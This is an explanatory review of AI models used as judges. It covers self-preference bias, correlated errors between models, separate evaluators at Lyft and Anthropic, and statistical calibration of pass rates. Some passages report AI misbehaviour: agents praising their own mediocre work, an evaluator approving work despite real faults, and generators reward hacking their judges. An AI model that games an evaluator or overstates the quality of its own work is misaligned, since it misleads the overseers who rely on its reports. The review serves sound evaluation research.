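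### Remedies and their costs

Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict seemed to help a lot. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' mathematics test, it cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answers from 57% to 19%, and Qwen2.5-32B's rate from 71% to 56%. But reasoning could do this simply by making the model a better judge.

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to judges that used reasoning and call the results inconsistent. Compared with runs without reasoning, the excess rose for three of five judges in mathematics but fell for all five on MMLU and for four of five in programming. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs include different numbers of questions. Reasoning also makes every verdict slower and more expensive.

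If familiarity causes the bias, making both answers read alike should reduce it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, and Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. Rewriting takes an extra model call for each answer and prevents the judge from considering the original style. Some of the fall may have occurred because rewriting brought the two answers closer in quality, which would also lower the DBG score of a judge that guesses.

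#### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, control for quality by comparing only answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers from 20 models to 100 requests. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. On deliberately difficult cases, this classification agreed with human experts about 80% of the time. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

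Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, and the researchers measured how often it chose that answer in both orders. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against its own answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

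The subtraction corrects for a judge's tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. Yang and colleagues argue that it also removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to prefer itself. The baseline uses pairs of answers from other models, and either answer can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its tastes.

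Their remedy is to prompt the judge to choose the better answer on each of five points: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority decides, whereas the original prompt had the judge score each answer separately on these points. The change reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Developers don't have to retrain the judge, and it remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers, but each verdict requires more computation.

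#### Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs. Researchers record activations on examples with and without some behaviour, find a direction that separates the two groups, and shift the activations along it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) studied a small Llama 3 model and found such a direction for recognising its own text. Steering along it could make the model claim or deny having written a text.

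In *Breaking the Mirror*, Roytburg, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used steering to reduce judges' unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, far more than prompting did. However, the steered judges were unstable when preferring their own answer was right. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have.

The 97% figure predates the evaluator quality baseline. In the later paper, Roytburg and colleagues warn that remedies developed without such a control may correct the wrong thing. A direction derived from a judge's votes for its own wrong answers could partly reflect uncertainty about hard questions.

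#### Consensus among several judges

*UDA* (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges without using human labels. Ten models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produce a set of Elo ratings, which rank the models by wins and losses, as in chess. A small neural network then adjusts how much each verdict changes the ratings, using information such as how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. The network is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all the judges.

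On 100 new prompts, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating the other judges gave them. After the adjustment, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The method is designed to produce agreement, so the narrower range doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate. The judges' average correlation with human rankings is better evidence of accuracy, and it rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

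Consensus requires many comparisons; the ten models made 450,000 on the main dataset of 500 prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best judges can become slightly less accurate and that the method may reinforce a bias most judges share.

### What remains once competence is controlled

Some judges still favour their own answers after these corrections. The strictest test is a variant of the evaluator quality baseline in which the other model must have reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. A judge that answered B will favour any response that concludes B, including its own, so the test keeps the final answer the same and lets only the reasoning and wording differ.

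In this variant, Roytburg and colleagues found an average excess across mathematics, MMLU and programming of about 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges, it was zero or negative. These three models are among the largest tested, so greater ability did not remove the bias. The experiment does not show whether the models recognised their own text or favoured it only because it was familiar.

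All eleven were open models from 2024. Yang and colleagues tested 20 newer models and checked whether each could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three showed a bias of 8 points or less in either direction. A developer therefore has to measure the bias of the particular judge, because they cannot infer its size or direction from how capable the model is.

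The remaining bias can matter less than the judge's ordinary mistakes. On MMLU, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it voted for its own answer 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more than if another model had given the wrong answer. If such cases made up a tenth of all comparisons, it would wrongly favour itself in 6.2% of all comparisons. About 1.9 points of that would be self-preference. The other 4.3 points would be mistakes it would also have made about another model's wrong answer, so hiding the authorship would not prevent them.

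## Whether a second model is an independent checker

Instead of hiding which model wrote an answer, evaluators can have a different model check it. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that some UK business leaders already use one AI to fact-check another. A different model cannot favour an answer because it wrote it, but it may have learned the same misconceptions. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each one.

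### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in 1,000 runs will both fail on the same run only once in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that a common set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program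 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of inputs. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would fail together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, roughly ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance.

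The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using programmers from two universities didn't help. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss common misunderstandings. The second explanation could also apply to AI findings, since any false finding that reaches a second evaluator has already passed the first.

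The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused them of making inaccurate statements. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

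### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

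Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because a well-written wrong option attracts people as well as models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed much of this agreement to wrong options that look right.

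*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of model similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right.

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they give the same answer to 75% of the questions, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and identical, fully confident models score 1. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

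Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult knowledge questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, which explained part of this correlation, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

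This can happen without favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues explain that a judge whose own answer to a question is wrong will accept the same answer from any model and reject the right one. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that continues, a second model will become less independent just as findings become harder for people to check.

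Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a small model on text from a larger one and may later use the larger one to judge the small one's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured their "student" models, especially smaller ones, and that the bias is hard to detect on subjective questions. To avoid it, a developer must know where the training data of the model being judged came from, which may not be clear from the model's name.

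### What shared mistakes do to a second check

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between AI judges' errors. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. By a standard formula, nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to about two independent judges.

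effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges at this correlation can't raise that number above 2.6. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed.

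Of the 10,000 candidate vulnerabilities, the first evaluator accepted 95 genuine and 495 false ones. A second evaluator with the same error rates accepts 5% of those false findings if its errors are independent and all of them if its errors coincide fully. In between, it accepts 5% + correlation × 95%. At the same correlation of 0.39, it accepts 42%, or 208 false findings, and by the same reasoning 92 genuine ones.

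| Correlation of errors | Genuine findings both accept | False findings both accept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 72 | 56% |
| 0.39 | 92 | 208 | 31% |
| 1 (identical) | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes more than a third of the gain in precision. The correlation for vulnerabilities could be higher or lower than the illustrative 0.39, which comes from a language task on which the judges were wrong about a third of the time. Kohli also deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagreed about, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

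Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that most shared failures occur because some questions are hard for every model. The median CAPA across 27,842 questions was 0.498, but the median correlation left after adjusting for each question's difficulty was about zero. Kohli could attribute only 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, but the two studies define difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, while the kind of adjustment Zinner used normally estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. Such an adjustment would also remove the correlation caused by any misconception that all the models share.

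For someone relying on a second check, the reason two evaluators fail together doesn't change the table. If hard cases fool both, the false findings still get through. Zinner also found that the groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a research paper that a conference had rejected. Nine AI systems acting as adjudicators read other AI systems' reviews of the paper, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority recommended rejection.

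That paper is one example from a much larger experiment. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review a sample of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They also simulated the later stages of peer review, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides, and compared the results with the human record.

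Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did. But all eight models together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, although this measure doesn't count valid concerns that only the models raised. When the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None made the models' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores.

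In the adjudication experiments, all nine systems together contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Nine independent adjudicators deciding by coin toss would all contradict the conference on only 0.2% of submissions. Some of the unanimous contradictions may be cases where the conference was wrong. The comparison also favours the human reviews, because the conference had used them to reach its decision.

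A good reviewer may add little to a panel. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that they used ChatGPT to compare the human reviews with those of Anthropic's Opus, and that AI systems think alike. King and Worthington also asked former editors, but Li doubts that the editors read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth. Even if King and Worthington are right that one AI review is better than one human review, seven more AI reviews may add very little.

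Shared weaknesses also make a panel easier to manipulate. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If the same rewriting raises several reviewers' scores, adding more such reviewers offers little protection.

### When a different model still helps

A partly independent check can still save a lot of work. At a correlation of 0.39, the second evaluator rejects 287 of the 495 false vulnerabilities and only three of the 95 genuine ones. A person then has 300 reports to confirm instead of 590. It makes sense to use a second model this way when a stronger test follows, as in security tools that switch models between stages before running the suspected attack.

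Using different models also helps find errors, because only one model needs to catch each error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Combining the systems' reports also combines their false positives, which Litvak did not measure.

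Voting is less promising. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge performed about as well as or better than the panel of nine. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to produce it. However, a developer has to test the models on cases with known answers to find out which is best.

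Larger models may not catch a smaller model's most confident errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 such errors by Jev, a cheap judging model. The median verdict of three larger language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. Such high agreement could also mean that some of the answers marked as correct were wrong.

A second model relies less on knowledge it shares with the generator when it gets information the generator didn't have. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether a review had caught a planted error, and gave them a record of each error. The models only had to match the review to the record, not find the error themselves. For numerical errors, the researchers had a model turn each complaint into a calculation, which they ran as a program.

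The overlap between evaluators can also be used to estimate how much they all missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes an imaginary conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and experts accept 120 of the 200. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. If those two reviewers are independent, all three reviewers missed about 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 acceptable papers.

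If the reviewers tend to nominate the same papers, the panel missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so it found 120 of at least 270, or at most 44%. Measuring the misses directly requires expert reviews. In the example, the conference can get 200 more of these, and auditing 192 of the 800 papers that no reviewer nominated would use almost all 200.

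## Separate and calibrated evaluators in translation and coding systems

A second model can be useful without being fully independent, and some companies already build one into their systems. In early 2026 the ride-hailing company Lyft described a translation system in which one model drafts and another evaluates, and Anthropic described a coding system with a similar division. Neither company published a controlled comparison of its system with and without a separate evaluator, so these engineering reports are better evidence of how such systems work than of how many errors the separation prevents.

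### Lyft's translation pipeline

Lyft used to translate most of its app's text manually, which slowed releases as it entered new markets. About 99% of the text users see now goes through an automated pipeline, according to InfoQ's *Lyft Scales Global Localization Using AI and Human-in-the-Loop Review* (2026). Lyft aims to have 95% of translations ready within 30 minutes.

sysdesign-wiki's *Scaling Localization with AI at Lyft* (2026), a summary of Lyft's engineering post, describes the process:

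1. A model called the drafter receives an English text, the target language and country, a glossary of Lyft's terms, and any placeholders that must stay unchanged, such as the one for a car's arrival time. It writes three different translations.
2. A second model, the evaluator, grades each translation "pass" or "revise" and explains why.
3. If any translation passes, the evaluator picks the best one.
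4. If all three fail, the drafter receives the evaluator's criticisms and writes three more. It gets at most three attempts.

The evaluator uses a four-part rubric to check that a translation keeps the full meaning without ambiguity, reads naturally to a native speaker in the target region, uses Lyft's official terms, and contains no spelling or grammar errors. Brand names and airport codes stay in English.

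The drafter is a fast model without extended reasoning, because Lyft thinks standard models already translate well. The evaluator is a reasoning model, which Lyft considers better at detecting small shifts in meaning or tone. Lyft asks for three drafts because a single draft tends to use the most likely phrasing, which may not suit the brand or the screen where it appears.

Lyft says it uses two models partly to prevent "the self-approval bias of a single model translating and evaluating its own work". It also argues that spotting errors is easier than translating perfectly, and that separate roles let it pay for a more capable model only where it needs one. Lyft did not test the claim about bias by having one model do both jobs.

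People still review the translations, but usually after users have started seeing them. The pipeline sends each text to the drafter and to a translation management system for human review at the same time. The AI translation can go live immediately, and the linguists' approved version replaces it later. InfoQ reports that about 95% of translations pass this review with minimal changes. The rest involve harder material, such as regional idioms and legal disclaimers.

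The 95% figure describes the whole pipeline, not the evaluator alone. The evaluator adds very little if 94% of the drafter's first attempts were good enough, but it may add a lot if only 70% were. Linguists may also leave an adequate translation unchanged even though they would have written it differently.

Retrying also gives the evaluator more chances to accept a bad translation. Suppose the drafter cannot translate a certain idiom, so all nine of its candidates are wrong, and the evaluator passes 5% of wrong translations. If the evaluator's mistakes are independent, it will pass at least one of the nine 37% of the time. The figure would be closer to 5% if the candidates all contained the same mistake and the evaluator treated them alike.

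Lyft has not published how often its evaluator agrees with its linguists. *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment* (Norris and Yanishevsky, 2026), from the translation company Smartling, compares models' verdicts with linguists' on nine sets of translations in logistics, IT and media. It counts a translation as publishable if linguists found no major or critical error in it. Panels of three to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the same translations.

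The panels' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. Macro-F1 combines precision and sensitivity for each of the two verdicts and averages the results, so a perfect panel would score 1. If 90% of translations were publishable, an evaluator that approved everything would score 0.47. The panels' low scores suggest that companies should keep their linguists, although Norris and Yanishevsky conclude that fully automated approval is viable.

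### Anthropic's coding harness

A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and passes work from one step to the next. *Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 Anthropic post by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes a harness that builds whole applications over several hours. Agents had tended to praise their own work confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre, so Rajasekaran had a separate agent judge it.

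The harness has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application in stages, and an evaluator tests each stage. Before the generator writes any code for a stage, it agrees with the evaluator on what the finished stage must do and how to test it.

The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would, and it checks the interface, the server and the database. It then grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives a description of the faults.

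In one test, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games. The stage that built the level editor had 27 criteria, including that a user could fill a rectangle with tiles by dragging the mouse. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. The code contained a function for filling rectangles, but releasing the mouse button didn't trigger it properly. A reviewer who only read the code might have seen the function and assumed that it worked.

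#### Making the evaluator stricter

Separating the evaluator from the generator did not by itself make it strict. In early runs, Claude as evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Its testing was also superficial. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grades seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

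For an earlier version that designed web pages, Rajasekaran had given the evaluator scored examples with a detailed breakdown of each score. The examples brought its grades closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and made them more consistent between rounds. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The generator and evaluator were both Claude, so they could still share errors learned in training.

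#### What the checking cost

The full harness took six hours and $200 to build the game maker, while a single agent took 20 minutes and $9, according to the tables in lans-log's *Harness design for long-running application development*, a bilingual copy of the post. Rajasekaran could play the game the harness produced, but the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. The harness also had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features, and the generator had far more time to build them. Each setup ran once, and Rajasekaran judged the results personally.

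A later run gives a better idea of what the checking cost. Rajasekaran asked a simplified harness running Claude Opus 4.6 for a music production program and had the evaluator check the program only after each complete build.

| Round | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.08 | $3.24 |
| 2 | $36.89 | $3.09 |
| 3 | $5.88 | $4.06 |

The three checks cost $10.39, about 8% of the $124.70 total. The second and third builds were meant to fix what the evaluator had found, and including them brings the cost of checking and repair to $53.16, or 43% of the total. The evaluator caught some substantial gaps, such as a recording button that switched on and off without capturing any sound.

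Rajasekaran found that Opus 4.6 could do some tasks reliably without an evaluator, so using one for those tasks was an unnecessary expense. The evaluator was still useful for work at the limit of what the model could do. Its usefulness also depended on what it could observe. It was less help in judging how the music sounded because Claude couldn't hear it.

### Correcting a pass rate

Rajasekaran adjusted the evaluator until its verdicts looked reasonable. Calibrating it would also require measuring its sensitivity and specificity against human labels on examples not used for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

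Once a developer knows the two rates, they can estimate what share of outputs is really good from the share that the evaluator passes. The evaluator passes some good outputs and some bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

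Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the evaluator must pass good outputs at a higher rate than bad ones.

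If an evaluator passes 70% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, the true share of good outputs is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%. Out of 1,000 outputs, roughly 545 are good and 455 are bad. The evaluator passes 518 of the good ones and 182 of the bad ones, 700 in total.

Now suppose the evaluator is judging its own work and is more lenient, so its specificity falls to 40%. It still passes 518 good outputs but now passes 273 bad ones, and the observed rate rises to about 79% even though the outputs are no better. If the developer corrects this rate using the old specificity of 60%, the result is 71%, which is still 16 points too high. The developer therefore has to measure specificity under the conditions of use, including whether the evaluator works in the original conversation or in a fresh context. In the experiments by Khullar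 and colleagues, a fresh context made verdicts stricter.

Raw pass rates can also be too low. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, the evaluator overstates the true rate when fewer than 89% of outputs are good and understates it when more are. If 95% of outputs are good, it would pass about 92%.

The correction applies only to the overall rate, so the developer in the example learns that about 182 of the 700 accepted outputs are bad, but not which ones. Lyft could use a corrected rate to estimate how many poor translations reach users before the linguists review them, but it would still need the review.

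Lyft's linguists could supply some of the labels, but they would also have to label translations the evaluator rejected, because reviewing just the ones it chose would measure only its precision.

### How many labels a correction needs

Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled outputs, so the corrected rate has a margin of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. The margin of error has three sources, and the table shows them for the 70% example with 10,000 judged outputs, 100 labelled bad outputs and 100 labelled good ones.

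| Source of uncertainty | Variance before dividing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Judged outputs | observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ 10,000 | 0.000021 |
| Labelled bad outputs | (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ 100 | 0.000496 |
| Labelled good outputs | (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ 100 | 0.000141 |

The standard error is the square root of the total, divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which gives 0.0257 ÷ 0.55, or about 4.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true rate is probably between 45% and 64%. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for limited samples, which hardly changes the result here.

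Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the labels. Judging 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 would only reduce the margin from 9.1 points to 9.0, while using 800 labels instead of 200 would reduce it to 4.8. Bad outputs account for three quarters of the total variance, so labelling more of them would help most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

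In one example, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, partly because the corrected rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. In the 70% example, the same width would require more than 700 labels. The reported intervals for six chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, were between 18 and 27 points wide on average.

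Developers may do better to ignore a poor judge's verdicts. If people label 200 randomly chosen outputs and the developer calculates the share that are good, the margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 9 points using the corrected judge. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can do better than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, a different set of requests.

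#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels in a different way. It starts with the human pass rate on a labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on all the outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for PPI++, a refined version:

true rate ≈ human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

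PPI++ sets the weight λ according to how informative the judge is, while the basic method fixes it at 1. Suppose people pass 52% of the sample, while the judge passes 68% of the sample and 70% of all outputs. The sample seems slightly worse than the outputs as a whole, so the basic method raises the estimate from 52% to 54%. If the judge is no better than chance, PPI++ sets λ close to zero and relies on the human labels.

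With 200 random labels, prediction-powered inference would have a margin of about 6 points in the running example, compared with 7 for human labels alone and 9 for the correction formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

The labelled sample has to resemble the outputs being measured. If a developer calibrates the judge on a set where 80% of outputs are good, and the judge passes 84% of the set, it appears to be only 4 points too generous. The basic method then subtracts 4 points from an observed pass rate of 70% on the new outputs and gives 66%, although the true rate is 55%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 55%, because a change in the share of good outputs doesn't affect it as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay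 the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

### What breaks a calibration

Both methods depend on human labels, and people disagree or make mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that any disagreement has been resolved in advance. Norris and Yanishevsky did not calculate how often Smartling's linguists agreed. They argue that in a commercial setting the linguists' verdicts define what counts as publishable, and that linguists disagree least about whether an error is major. This argument is reasonable if the linguists apply the same standard. If one linguist would pass 50% of translations and another 60%, the corrected rate depends on who did the labelling, and the confidence interval won't reflect the difference.

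Random labelling mistakes matter most when bad outputs are rare. If 95% of 1,000 translations are good and linguists mislabel 10% at random, they correctly label 45 as bad but also label 95 good ones as bad. A perfect judge would reject only 45 of those 140, so its specificity would appear to be 32%. The correction would then change the judge's accurate 95% pass rate to 86%.

#### A changed generator

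A judge's error rates can differ between generators, because some models' mistakes are harder to spot. Fiedler tested this by having Mistral Large judge Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but most methods did not detect this.

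| Method | Estimated advantage for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with a shared calibration made the error much worse, because the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. In mathematics, the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly, but the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost equal. Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's sensitivity and specificity for each generator, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between generators.

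When a company replaces its generator, the observed pass rate can change even if the quality does not. This could happen if Lyft calibrated its evaluator on one drafter's translations and then switched to another drafter. Replacing the evaluator takes less work, because the company can run the new one on outputs that people have already labelled.

Calibration can also fail when neither model changes. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge agreeing less with people when the cases it evaluates change, for instance because users behave differently or the company changes its policies. In tests with two judge models, repeatedly recalibrating the prompt could restore performance, but the best time to recalibrate depended on the model and the cost.

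Developers could label fewer cases if they could predict when recalibration was worthwhile. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested whether the difference in a judge's accuracy between subject areas could predict this, but the relationship did not hold reliably with a second generator. Recalibrating directly on labelled cases from the new area still worked. The study also found that a judge's ability to rank answers and the accuracy of its stated probabilities can change independently, so a developer who checks only the rankings could miss a drift in the probabilities.

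A judge can also be correct on average but useless for individual outputs. *Who Drifted* (2026) calibrated a cheap Gemini model against a stronger judge, using 600 answers to fit the correction and another 600 to test it. The correction removed almost all of the cheap model's average bias on every quality it rated. The corrected helpfulness scores were still informative, but the cheap model's verbosity scores carried almost no information about the stronger judge's, so correcting them did little more than give every answer the average score.

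#### A generator trained against the judge

Training a generator to satisfy a judge can change the judge's error rates, because the generator learns which outputs the judge wrongly accepts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), generators eventually received almost the maximum score from the judges used to train them. Evaluation with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed severe reward hacking in the generators trained with judges that did not use reasoning. These generators had learned to score well without doing the task well.

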